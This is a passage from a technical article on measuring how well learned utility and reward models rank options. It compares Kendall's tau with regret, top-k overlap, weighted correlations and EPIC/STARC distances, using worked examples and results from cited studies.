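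Separate regional scores leave out pairs of configurations from different regions. With ten equal regions, these are 90 percent of all pairs. The tester should fill in a ten-by-ten grid with the share of discordant pairs for each combination of regions. Each cell contains less data than the whole test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, so a region with 1,000 independent checks and no errors has an upper limit of 0.3 percent on its error rate, compared with 0.03 percent for 10,000 checks. The lowest of many regional scores may be low by chance, so the tester should confirm it on new configurations.

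Selecting a band by the learned utility instead of the true one can be misleading. In the third row of the first table, the learned utility puts the ten worst configurations at the top in their correct order, so tau within its top ten is 1. Clémençon and Vayatis show more generally that minimising the ranking error among the items a program ranks highest favours items that are easy to order over good ones. Their alternative also gives credit for placing good items in the top group. The tester could report tau within the true top 1 percent and the share of those configurations that the learned utility also places in its top 1 percent.

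Weighted versions of tau combine these concerns in one number by giving more weight to pairs near the top. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses a version of Kendall's distance in which swapping two neighbours matters less near the bottom. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) describes a version of tau that weights each pair by the product of two position weights. If position r has weight 1/r, reversing the order of the best 100 of 10,000 configurations lowers a perfect score to 0.46, compared with 0.9998 for unweighted tau.

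However, the same formula can hide the other mistake, moving the worst ten configurations to the top. If the positions come from the true ranking, the score is 0.9996, higher than the unweighted 0.996, because every discordant pair includes a configuration with almost no weight. If the positions come from the learned ranking, the score is 0.15. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* warns that, in long rankings, product weights can't detect an exchange between a top item and a low one. A tester who uses such a score should compute it with positions from each ranking.

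### Searching for bad pairs

All these checks are limited to the configurations in the sample. A deliberate search looks for the worst mistake anywhere in the domain. When the tester knows the true utility u, the program can look for the pair x, y that maximises

u(x) − u(y), subject to û(x) ≤ û(y),

where û is the learned utility. For the example on the unit square, the answer is x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0). The true utilities are 2 and 1, while the learned utility rates both at 1. Raising f₂ slightly at y reverses the pair, so the learned utility can misorder configurations whose true utilities differ by almost 1, a third of the full range. Random sampling would rarely produce a pair this bad.

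For complicated functions, the search may need guidance. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a program would fail. The program failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training. In a simulated driving task, the median number of runs needed to find a crash dropped from 1,000 to 5. In a task where a simulated human body had to stay standing, the median needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. A tester could similarly record where a learned utility went wrong after its first ten answers and search those areas again after thirty, though this works only if later mistakes resemble earlier ones.

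In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for mistakes in reward models of text. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, they start with a language model that normally writes good responses. At each step, they favour whichever of its most likely next words leads to the lowest reward. The result should be a good response that the reward model scores below a bad one. This method found more of these responses than random changes to the text or prompts about particular attributes. The simpler methods also worked reasonably well for finding bad responses with high rewards.

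They then added corrected examples to the training data. The new reward model kept its accuracy on ordinary test pairs and was on average more robust to changes in the text such as misspellings or repetition. The difference between the two models was therefore hard to see from the ordinary test score. In the search, other language models judged whether the generated responses were good or bad, so some of the apparent failures could be the judges' mistakes.

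A search for mistakes can show that one exists but not how common mistakes are, and a search that finds none may have been a poor one. The tester should report the search results separately from tau, because adding deliberately chosen pairs to the random sample would change what tau measures.

### Guarantees from the model's structure

Some properties hold everywhere because of how the model is built. For example, the utility of Dewancker and colleagues is increasing, so it orders dominated pairs correctly even in regions without test points, apart from ties caused by rounding.

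Ordinary neural networks have no such guarantee. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues trained networks on data where the output should rise or fall with certain inputs, as a car's fuel economy should fall when its weight rises. They used a solver, a program for logical and arithmetic constraints, to look for inputs where a network breaks this rule. For the type of network they studied, the solver always finds a violation if one exists. In the fuel economy data, up to half of the data points were part of a violation, even though the networks tested were the best from their search over designs.

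Their remedy replaces the network's prediction at x with its highest prediction at any point that is no better than x on the relevant inputs. The resulting function never decreases, and its mean squared error on the fuel economy data was between 9.19 and 9.63, compared with 9.33 for the original network. However, the function can be flat in places, so it may give both points in a dominated pair the same score instead of ordering them correctly.

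Other methods train the network to be increasing and then check the result. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) penalises violations at 1,024 random points in each training step. Random points can't prove that the network is increasing over the whole domain, so the method runs a separate verification and increases the penalty if the network fails. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) also runs a separate check and applies the penalty at any violations it finds.

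None of this determines the order of any trade-off pair. If x is better on one metric and y on another, some increasing utilities rank x higher and others rank y higher. Every pair on the efficient frontier is of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Sill that an increasing network can approximate any sufficiently smooth increasing function as closely as desired at every point. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network trained on a few dozen answers will learn the true utility.

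Guaranteeing the order of trade-off pairs requires a stronger assumption about the true utility, such as that it is a weighted sum f₁ + kf₂. If that assumption is true and the user's answers show that k is between 1.8 and 2.2, the program can correctly order every trade-off pair in the domain except those in which the difference on f₁ is 1.8 to 2.2 times the difference on f₂.

### The case for the global score

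A test that required the correct order for every pair of configurations would be almost useless for comparing methods, because nearly every learned utility would fail it. Even if the utility is a weighted sum of two metrics and the questions are chosen perfectly, 20 noise-free answers leave a small interval of possible weights, and the order of some pairs depends on where in that interval the true weight lies. Tau distinguishes a method that misorders 2 percent of pairs from one that misorders 10 percent.

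An average over the domain is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows how the learned utility will be used. If every pair is equally likely to matter, the share of discordant pairs equals the probability that the utility ranks a pair wrongly. Choosing particular regions to test requires a guess about future use, and a researcher could report only those with good scores. Dewancker and colleagues used the same held-out configurations for all three ways of choosing questions, so the average scores allow a fair comparison of those methods, even though each learned utility may be less accurate in some regions.

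A method with a tau of 0.95 over the whole domain can still be worse than one with 0.94 in the region that matters once the use is known. If the tester publishes the held-out configurations with their true and learned utilities, the bank can check this later without repeating the experiment. When it learns which systems it can build and afford, it can compute tau on the configurations closest to them, provided the original sample contains enough such configurations.

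## Checking whether a high score leads to good choices

People usually use a learned utility to choose one good configuration. *Regret* measures the quality of that choice directly. It is the true utility of the best available configuration minus that of the configuration the learned utility ranks first. In the first bank example, where the learned utility ranked D first instead of C, the regret was 0.15. Regret can be large when tau is high and small when tau is low, so the most useful experiments report both a rank score and an outcome measure such as regret.

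### Rank scores and outcomes on the same problems

Khan and colleagues did this for their four simulated problems, using three kinds of learned utility. The linear one adds up the metrics with learned weights. The adaptable one first passes each metric through a curve whose shape and direction it learns. The informed one uses the same curves, but an expert specifies beforehand whether each metric should be high or low and over what range it matters.

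They fitted each utility to only 10 examples. An optimiser then tried 800 settings to find the one with the highest learned utility. They scored that setting by the expert's true utility and averaged the scores over five runs. They did this with random examples and again with biased ones like those in company records. Each biased example was the best of 1,000 random settings. The last column gives the best true utility found in 10 million random draws, which approximates the highest possible score.

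| Problem | Learned utility | Tau (random examples) | Outcome (random) | Tau (biased examples) | Outcome (biased) | Approximate best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | Informed | 0.88 | 1.000 | 0.88 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Adaptable | 0.45 | 0.426 | 0.43 | 0.353 | |
| | Linear | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.55 | 0.347 | |
| DTLZ2 | Informed | 0.80 | 0.701 | 0.87 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| | Adaptable | 0.74 | 0.700 | 0.77 | 0.700 | |
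| | Linear | 0.71 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.700 | |
| Car | Informed | 0.64 | 0.806 | 0.06 | 0.803 | 0.816 |
| | Adaptable | 0.43 | 0.585 | −0.05 | 0.388 | |
| | Linear | 0.08 | 0.497 | −0.01 | 0.310 | |
| Water | Informed | 0.56 | 0.201 | 0.42 | 0.208 | 0.413 |
| | Adaptable | 0.53 | 0.177 | 0.21 | 0.208 | |
| | Linear | 0.54 | 0.166 | 0.42 | 0.208 | |

On the car problem, biased examples lower the informed utility's tau from 0.64 to 0.06, so it orders only 53 percent of random pairs correctly. Yet the regret is about 0.01 in both cases. Khan and colleagues suggest that the expert's information is enough to guide the optimiser to a good area, and that the biased examples, which come from that area, train the utility to rank configurations there.

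A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a learned utility puts the best 3 percent of configurations first, in perfect order, and orders the rest at random. Its average tau is the share of pairs that include at least one configuration from the top 3 percent, which is 1 − 0.97² = 0.059. A utility with a tau of 0.06 can therefore lead to perfect choices. A high tau among the best few percent would have confirmed the explanation, but Khan and colleagues don't report tau for that group. The other two utilities fitted to biased examples also have a tau near 0, and their outcomes are poor, so the low tau alone didn't distinguish good choices from bad ones.

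On the water problem, the informed utility orders 78 percent of pairs correctly, but its choice is worth less than half of the approximate best. Khan and colleagues think the utility needed more examples. The form of the utility may also have contributed. For the water problem, the expert's utility is

0.2f₁f₂ + 0.4f₃f₄ + 0.4(2 min(0.5, f₅))²,

and all three learned utilities are sums of one term per metric, so they can't represent the products exactly.

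For example, suppose the true utility is f₁ × f₂ and the learned utility is f₁ + f₂. On the unit square, they order 11 in 12 pairs of configurations the same way, so tau is 0.83. But suppose the only achievable configurations lie on or below the curve √f₁ + √f₂ = 1. The sum is highest at the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the product is 0. The product is highest in the middle, at (0.25, 0.25), where the sum is at its lowest on the curve. A program that maximises the sum therefore picks a configuration with the lowest possible true utility, and tau along the curve is −1.

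We don't know whether this happened in the water problem, but it would fit the other results. In the car problem, the product accounts for at most 0.3 of the total utility, compared with 0.6 in the water problem. The ZDT3 utility is entirely a product, but both factors can reach their maximum together, so the sum and the product have the same best configuration, which the informed utility found.

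### Choosing by prediction or by measurement

The largest study of this question, *Accuracy Can Lie* (Chen, Gong and Chen, 2025), is about software tuning. It combined 10 models that predict a configuration's performance with 17 *tuners*, the programs that search for a good configuration, on 29 software systems. The researchers ran each experiment 30 times, and the experiments took 13 months in total. The study covers 13,612 cases, which include measurements of model accuracy as well as tuning results.

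They measured accuracy by the average percentage error and by the mean rank difference that Nair and colleagues used, which depends only on ranks. Chen and colleagues divide the rank difference by the number of test configurations, because an error of ten places matters more in a list of 50 than in a list of 1,000.

Neither measure predicted the tuning results well. The most accurate model gave the best result, or the least accurate model the worst, in only 14 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the setting. Picking one of the ten models at random would succeed in about 10 percent of cases, so accuracy helped somewhat. But in up to 97 percent of cases, the correlation between accuracy and tuning quality was mostly negligible and sometimes negative.

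How the tuner uses the model seems to matter more. A batch tuner fits the model once and returns the configuration with the best predicted performance. A sequential tuner keeps measuring new configurations, updates the model after each one and returns the configuration with the best measured performance. Chen and colleagues compared the best tuner of each kind with the best model-free tuner, which uses only measurements, giving each tuner the same number of measurements.

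| Kind of tuner | Better than model-free | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 16 systems | 10 | 3 |
| Batch | 0 systems | 1 | 28 |

For XGBoost, a machine learning tool with about 2,000 configurations, the best batch tuner used a model fitted to 55 measurements to predict the running time of every configuration. The configuration it picked took 33.6 minutes on average, compared with 14.9 minutes for the model-free tuner's choice. A better search couldn't have helped, because the batch tuner had already searched all the predictions and the error was in the model's predictions for the configurations it ranked first.

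Optimising a learned utility without asking the user anything further loosely resembles batch tuning, although the models in batch tuning predict measured performance rather than preferences. If the program shows the user its leading candidates before making the final choice, the user may be able to correct the learned utility's mistakes. The analogy suggests asking how long that shortlist would have to be.

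### How often the best option makes the shortlist

In *Emulation of utility functions over a set of permutations*, Wilson, Henderson and Quigley (2019) give a formula that links tau to the length of the shortlist. They want to find the best order for a set of engineering tests on new hardware. Calculating the true expected utility of one order is slow, so they fit a faster *surrogate* function, use it to rank all the orders, and calculate the true expected utility only for a shortlist of the top M.

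Let R be the number of options, δ the number of discordant pairs, and N(R, δ) the number of possible rankings of R options with exactly δ discordant pairs. If the best option is in position m of the surrogate's ranking, it forms m − 1 discordant pairs with the options above it. The other R − 1 options must supply the remaining δ − m + 1. The probability that the best option is in position m is therefore

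N(R − 1, δ − m + 1) / N(R, δ),

and adding this up from m = 1 to M gives the probability that it is on the shortlist.

In the bank's first example, R is 5, δ is 3 and the best system is ranked second. There are 15 rankings with three discordant pairs, which give a tau of 0.4. The best system comes first in 6 of them, second in 5, third in 3 and fourth in 1. If all 15 were equally likely, it would be first 40 percent of the time, in the top two 73 percent of the time and in the top three 93 percent of the time.

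The best configuration is much less likely to rank first when there are more options. With 10,000 configurations and a tau of 0.9615, the best score of 2016, we estimate that the best configuration has about a 1 percent chance of ranking first, a 64 percent chance of being in the top 100 and a 95 percent chance of being in the top 300.

The formula assumes that all rankings with the same number of discordant pairs are equally likely, which usually isn't true of real mistakes. For example, a learned utility that gives accuracy too little weight will rank every accurate and expensive system too low, including the best system if it is one of them. The formula also requires tau over all the options, not just a sample, and Wilson and colleagues warn that this value is unknown in practice.

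One guarantee doesn't assume that all rankings are equally likely. If there are δ discordant pairs, the learned utility can't rank the best configuration lower than position δ + 1, because each configuration ranked above it adds a discordant pair. But for 10,000 configurations, this rules out some positions only if tau is above 0.9996.

Choosing an option other than the best may lose almost no utility. Wilson and colleagues give a worked example with nine tests, which can be done in 362,880 orders. They fitted the surrogate to 60 random orders and checked the 40 orders that it ranked highest. It ranked the true best order second. The order it ranked first was actually fifth best, with an expected utility of 0.9185208, compared with 0.9185209 for the best.

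They also compared fitting the surrogate by maximising its Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation with the transformed true values. In each of 100 simulations with nine tests, they fitted it to 50 random orders and then checked the top 50. With their preferred surrogate, they found the true best in 73 percent of simulations using Pearson, and in 13 percent using either Spearman or Kendall. The true values were calculated exactly, so their sizes contained real information that the rank correlations ignored. Rank correlations may also be harder to maximise, since small changes in the surrogate often don't affect them. A tester could still score the fitted surrogate by tau, but the result suggests that a program shouldn't discard reliable information about sizes when fitting just because the final test is about order.

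### Reward models and the behaviour they produce

In reinforcement learning, a learned reward guides thousands of small changes in behaviour, so its effect is harder to predict from a ranking test. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports both kinds of result. Its method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 takes one recording of behaviour from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return using a smooth approximation to ranking, and adjusts the reward to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings.

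They compared R4 with RbRL, which also learns from ratings, and with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. They simulated the feedback from each environment's own reward, so that reward serves as the true utility. For three simulated robots, they report the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (the version of tau-b for recordings of behaviour) and the trained agent's true return, averaged over five runs.

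| Method | Walker: coefficient | Walker: return | Cheetah: coefficient | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: coefficient | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.717 | 737 | 0.596 | 748 | 0.631 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.652 | 627 | 0.811 | 502 | 0.145 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.539 | 367 | 0.837 | 496 | 0.164 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.468 | 246 | 0.883 | 464 | 0.354 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.264 | 77 | 0.020 | 111 | −0.012 | 5 |

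For the walker, the coefficient ranks the five methods in the same order as the returns. For the cheetah, it reverses the order of the top four. R4 has the highest return with a coefficient of 0.596, while PEBBLE has the highest coefficient, 0.883, and a much lower return. Computing tau between the coefficients and the returns gives 1 for the walker, −0.2 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the humanoid.

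The exact reversal may be partly luck, since the returns of PEBBLE, SURF and QPA differ by less than 40 points and each has a standard deviation above 100. R4's lead of about 250 points is less likely to be luck. But the coefficients for different methods may not be comparable, because Kharyal and colleagues computed them on recordings that the agents produced during training. An agent that soon learns to run well will produce mostly good recordings, and this narrow range of quality could have lowered R4's coefficient for the cheetah. However, R4 also had the best agents in the other two environments, and its coefficient was the highest there. Scoring all five rewards on one shared set of recordings would show whether the difference in recordings explains R4's low coefficient.

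There is also a theoretical reason why a high rank score may not lead to good training results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses how long a language model takes to reach a given gain in true reward when trained by *policy gradient*, a method that makes responses with above-average reward more likely. It proves that training is slow if the reward model has low *reward variance*, meaning that it gives similar rewards to most of the responses that the initial language model writes. This holds even if the reward model ranks those responses correctly.

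Suppose three responses, X, Y and Z, have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model 1 gives them 0, 0.01 and 1, which is the right order. Reward model 2 gives them 0, 1 and 0.9, which wrongly puts Y above Z. Their taus are 1 and 1/3. If the program trains a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, the true reward initially rises at a rate of

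Σ pᵢ²(uᵢ − ū)(rᵢ − r̄),

where pᵢ is the probability of response i, uᵢ its true reward, rᵢ its learned reward, and ū and r̄ are the averages under the initial probabilities.

| Initial probabilities of X, Y and Z | Rate with reward model 1 | Rate with reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.0007 | 0.061 |
| One third each | 0.056 | 0.050 |

If the language model rarely writes Z, it improves about 85 times faster at first with the less accurate reward model, because that reward model gives the two common responses clearly different scores. If all three responses are equally likely, the language model improves slightly faster with the accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* likewise concludes that different reward models work better for different initial language models, so a benchmark that scores reward models without considering the language model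 can't identify the best one for training in general.

Accuracy still affects where training leads. With enough training and no penalty for moving away from the initial model, reward model 1 leads to Z, which has a true reward of 1, and reward model 2 leads to Y, which has a true reward of 0.5. But a developer who can train only briefly might reasonably prefer reward model 2.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the responses, so it depends on n but not on the reward variance. The learned utility from earlier puts the worst 0.1 percent of options first and ranks the rest correctly, for a tau of 0.996. If a program draws n random options and keeps the one with the highest learned utility, we can calculate the average percentile of its choice in the true ranking, where 100 is the best.

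| Options drawn | Average true percentile of the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 30 | 94 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 37 |

Drawing more options improves the choice up to about 30 options. Beyond that, the growing chance of drawing one of the terrible options outweighs the benefit. Researchers call this pattern *overoptimisation*. The learned utility and its tau are the same in every row, so to predict the outcome, a tester also needs to know how many options the program will draw.

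### Measures closer to the decision

When the true utility is known, as in a simulation, the tester can use regret as an alternative to tau. Regret is the difference in true utility between the best configuration in the same held-out set and the one the learned utility ranks first. It is noisy because it depends on a single choice, and a learned utility may have zero regret by luck while ranking the other configurations badly.

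The tester can get a steadier measure by drawing many small sets of options, picking the option with the highest learned utility from each, and averaging the regret. With sets of two, the regret is the gap between the options if the learned utility misorders them, and zero otherwise. In the bank example, three of the ten pairs are discordant, with gaps of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40, so the average regret over all ten is 0.06. When all five systems are available, the regret is 0.15. The tester should use sets about as large as those the program will choose from, and draw them in a similar way.

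Measuring regret requires a true utility whose differences are meaningful. If the true utility is hidden, the tester can compare the program's choices with a person's. Khan and colleagues did this for a system that detects trapped objects in cars. They learned a utility from 30 past examples, which eight expert rules ranked in different ways. They then used the utility to set the system's 15 parameters for seven product variants. For six of the variants, the resulting settings matched or beat the expert's on all four quality metrics. This is good evidence that the choices were useful, but it doesn't show how much better the best possible settings would have been.

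*Top-k overlap* is the share of the true best k options that the learned utility also places in its top k. Computing it requires knowing only which options are best, not their utility values. In the bank example, the overlap is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. The choice of k matters just as much in a long ranking. If the learned utility reverses the order of the best 100 of 10,000 configurations, the overlap is 1 for k = 100 and 0 for k = 10.

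Top-weighted correlations give more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking without imposing a sharp cutoff. One example is *average precision (AP) correlation*, which researchers use to compare search rankings. For each option after the first in the learned ranking, it computes the share of options ranked above that option that truly belong above it. It then averages these shares, doubles the average and subtracts 1. In the bank example, the shares are 0, 1/2, 1 and 3/4, so the AP correlation is 0.125, compared with a tau of 0.4. If the only mistake were a swap of the best two systems, the AP correlation would be 0.5, while a swap of the worst two would give 0.875, although tau would be 0.8 in both cases.

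But AP correlation gives every position equal weight in its average, so the top few still have little effect on the score in a long ranking. Reversing the best 100 of 10,000 options gives an AP correlation of 0.98, which is lower than the tau of 0.9998 but still high. Moving the worst ten to the top gives 0.986. Tau with weights of 1/r falls much further for both mistakes if r is the position in the learned ranking, but the score then depends heavily on a handful of options.

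For reward functions in sequential tasks, testers can also use a distance such as EPIC. For a single choice with no later steps, the EPIC distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation, so it depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the learned utility is the cube of the true one, the distance for the earlier configurations F, G, H and J is about 0.19, even though the order is perfect and the regret is 0.

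STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a related family of distances. Like EPIC, it removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour, then puts both rewards on a common scale and measures how far apart they are. Its distances give both upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, but some versions require knowing how likely each action is to lead to each new state.

A small average error doesn't by itself guarantee a good choice. Suppose true utilities range from 0 to 1, and the learned utility is exactly right for 9,999 of 10,000 configurations but gives the worst one a value of 1.01. The average error is about 0.0001, but choosing the configuration with the highest learned utility gives a regret of 1. A limit on the largest error is more useful. If the learned utility is within e of the true one everywhere, it can't reverse the order of two configurations whose true utilities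 differ by more than 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. Establishing that limit requires searching the whole domain or making a strong assumption about the utility.

| Measure | Bank example | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | The true order of the held-out options | Any special attention to the best options |
| AP correlation | 0.125 | The true order of the held-out options | Equal treatment of pairs; still mild in long rankings |
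| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | The true best options and a choice of k | The order within the top k and everything below it |
| Regret | 0.15 | True utility values and a realistic set of options | Information about options the program doesn't choose |
| EPIC distance | 0.37 | Values of both rewards and a distribution of steps | Indifference to changes of scale that keep the order |
| STARC distance | – | Values of both rewards and, for some versions, a model of the environment | Simplicity, and the same indifference as EPIC |

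### Where the global score still helps

Khan and colleagues' results also give a good reason to use tau. In seven of the eight combinations of problem and training data, the informed utility had the highest tau of the three and the best outcome. In the eighth, the water problem with biased examples, all three outcomes were the same. A researcher who used tau to choose among the three methods would therefore have got the best outcome every time, although tau was a poor guide to how good that outcome would be.

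Tau was less reliable when the utilities' tau values were closer. The adaptable and linear utilities had different outcomes in five combinations, and in four of these the utility with the lower tau did better. Their tau values differed by at most 0.12 in those four cases, and the results are averages of only five runs.

Outcomes can also fail to distinguish between methods. On DTLZ2, all six learned utilities reached between 0.700 and 0.702 of a possible 0.703, although their taus ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. Almost any sensible utility finds a good configuration there, so the outcome is weak evidence of which method learned more of the expert's preferences. How much a method learned could matter when the same utility is used to choose from a different feasible region.

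Regret also depends on the optimiser, the number of trials and the available options. If one method has lower regret than another, the tester has to work out whether it learned a better utility or the optimiser had an easier search. Tau on a shared held-out set avoids this problem, and it uses every configuration in the set instead of one choice per run. Tau is a reasonable main score for comparing learning methods before anyone knows how their utilities will be used. A bank about to choose a system should give more weight to regret on the systems it could build.
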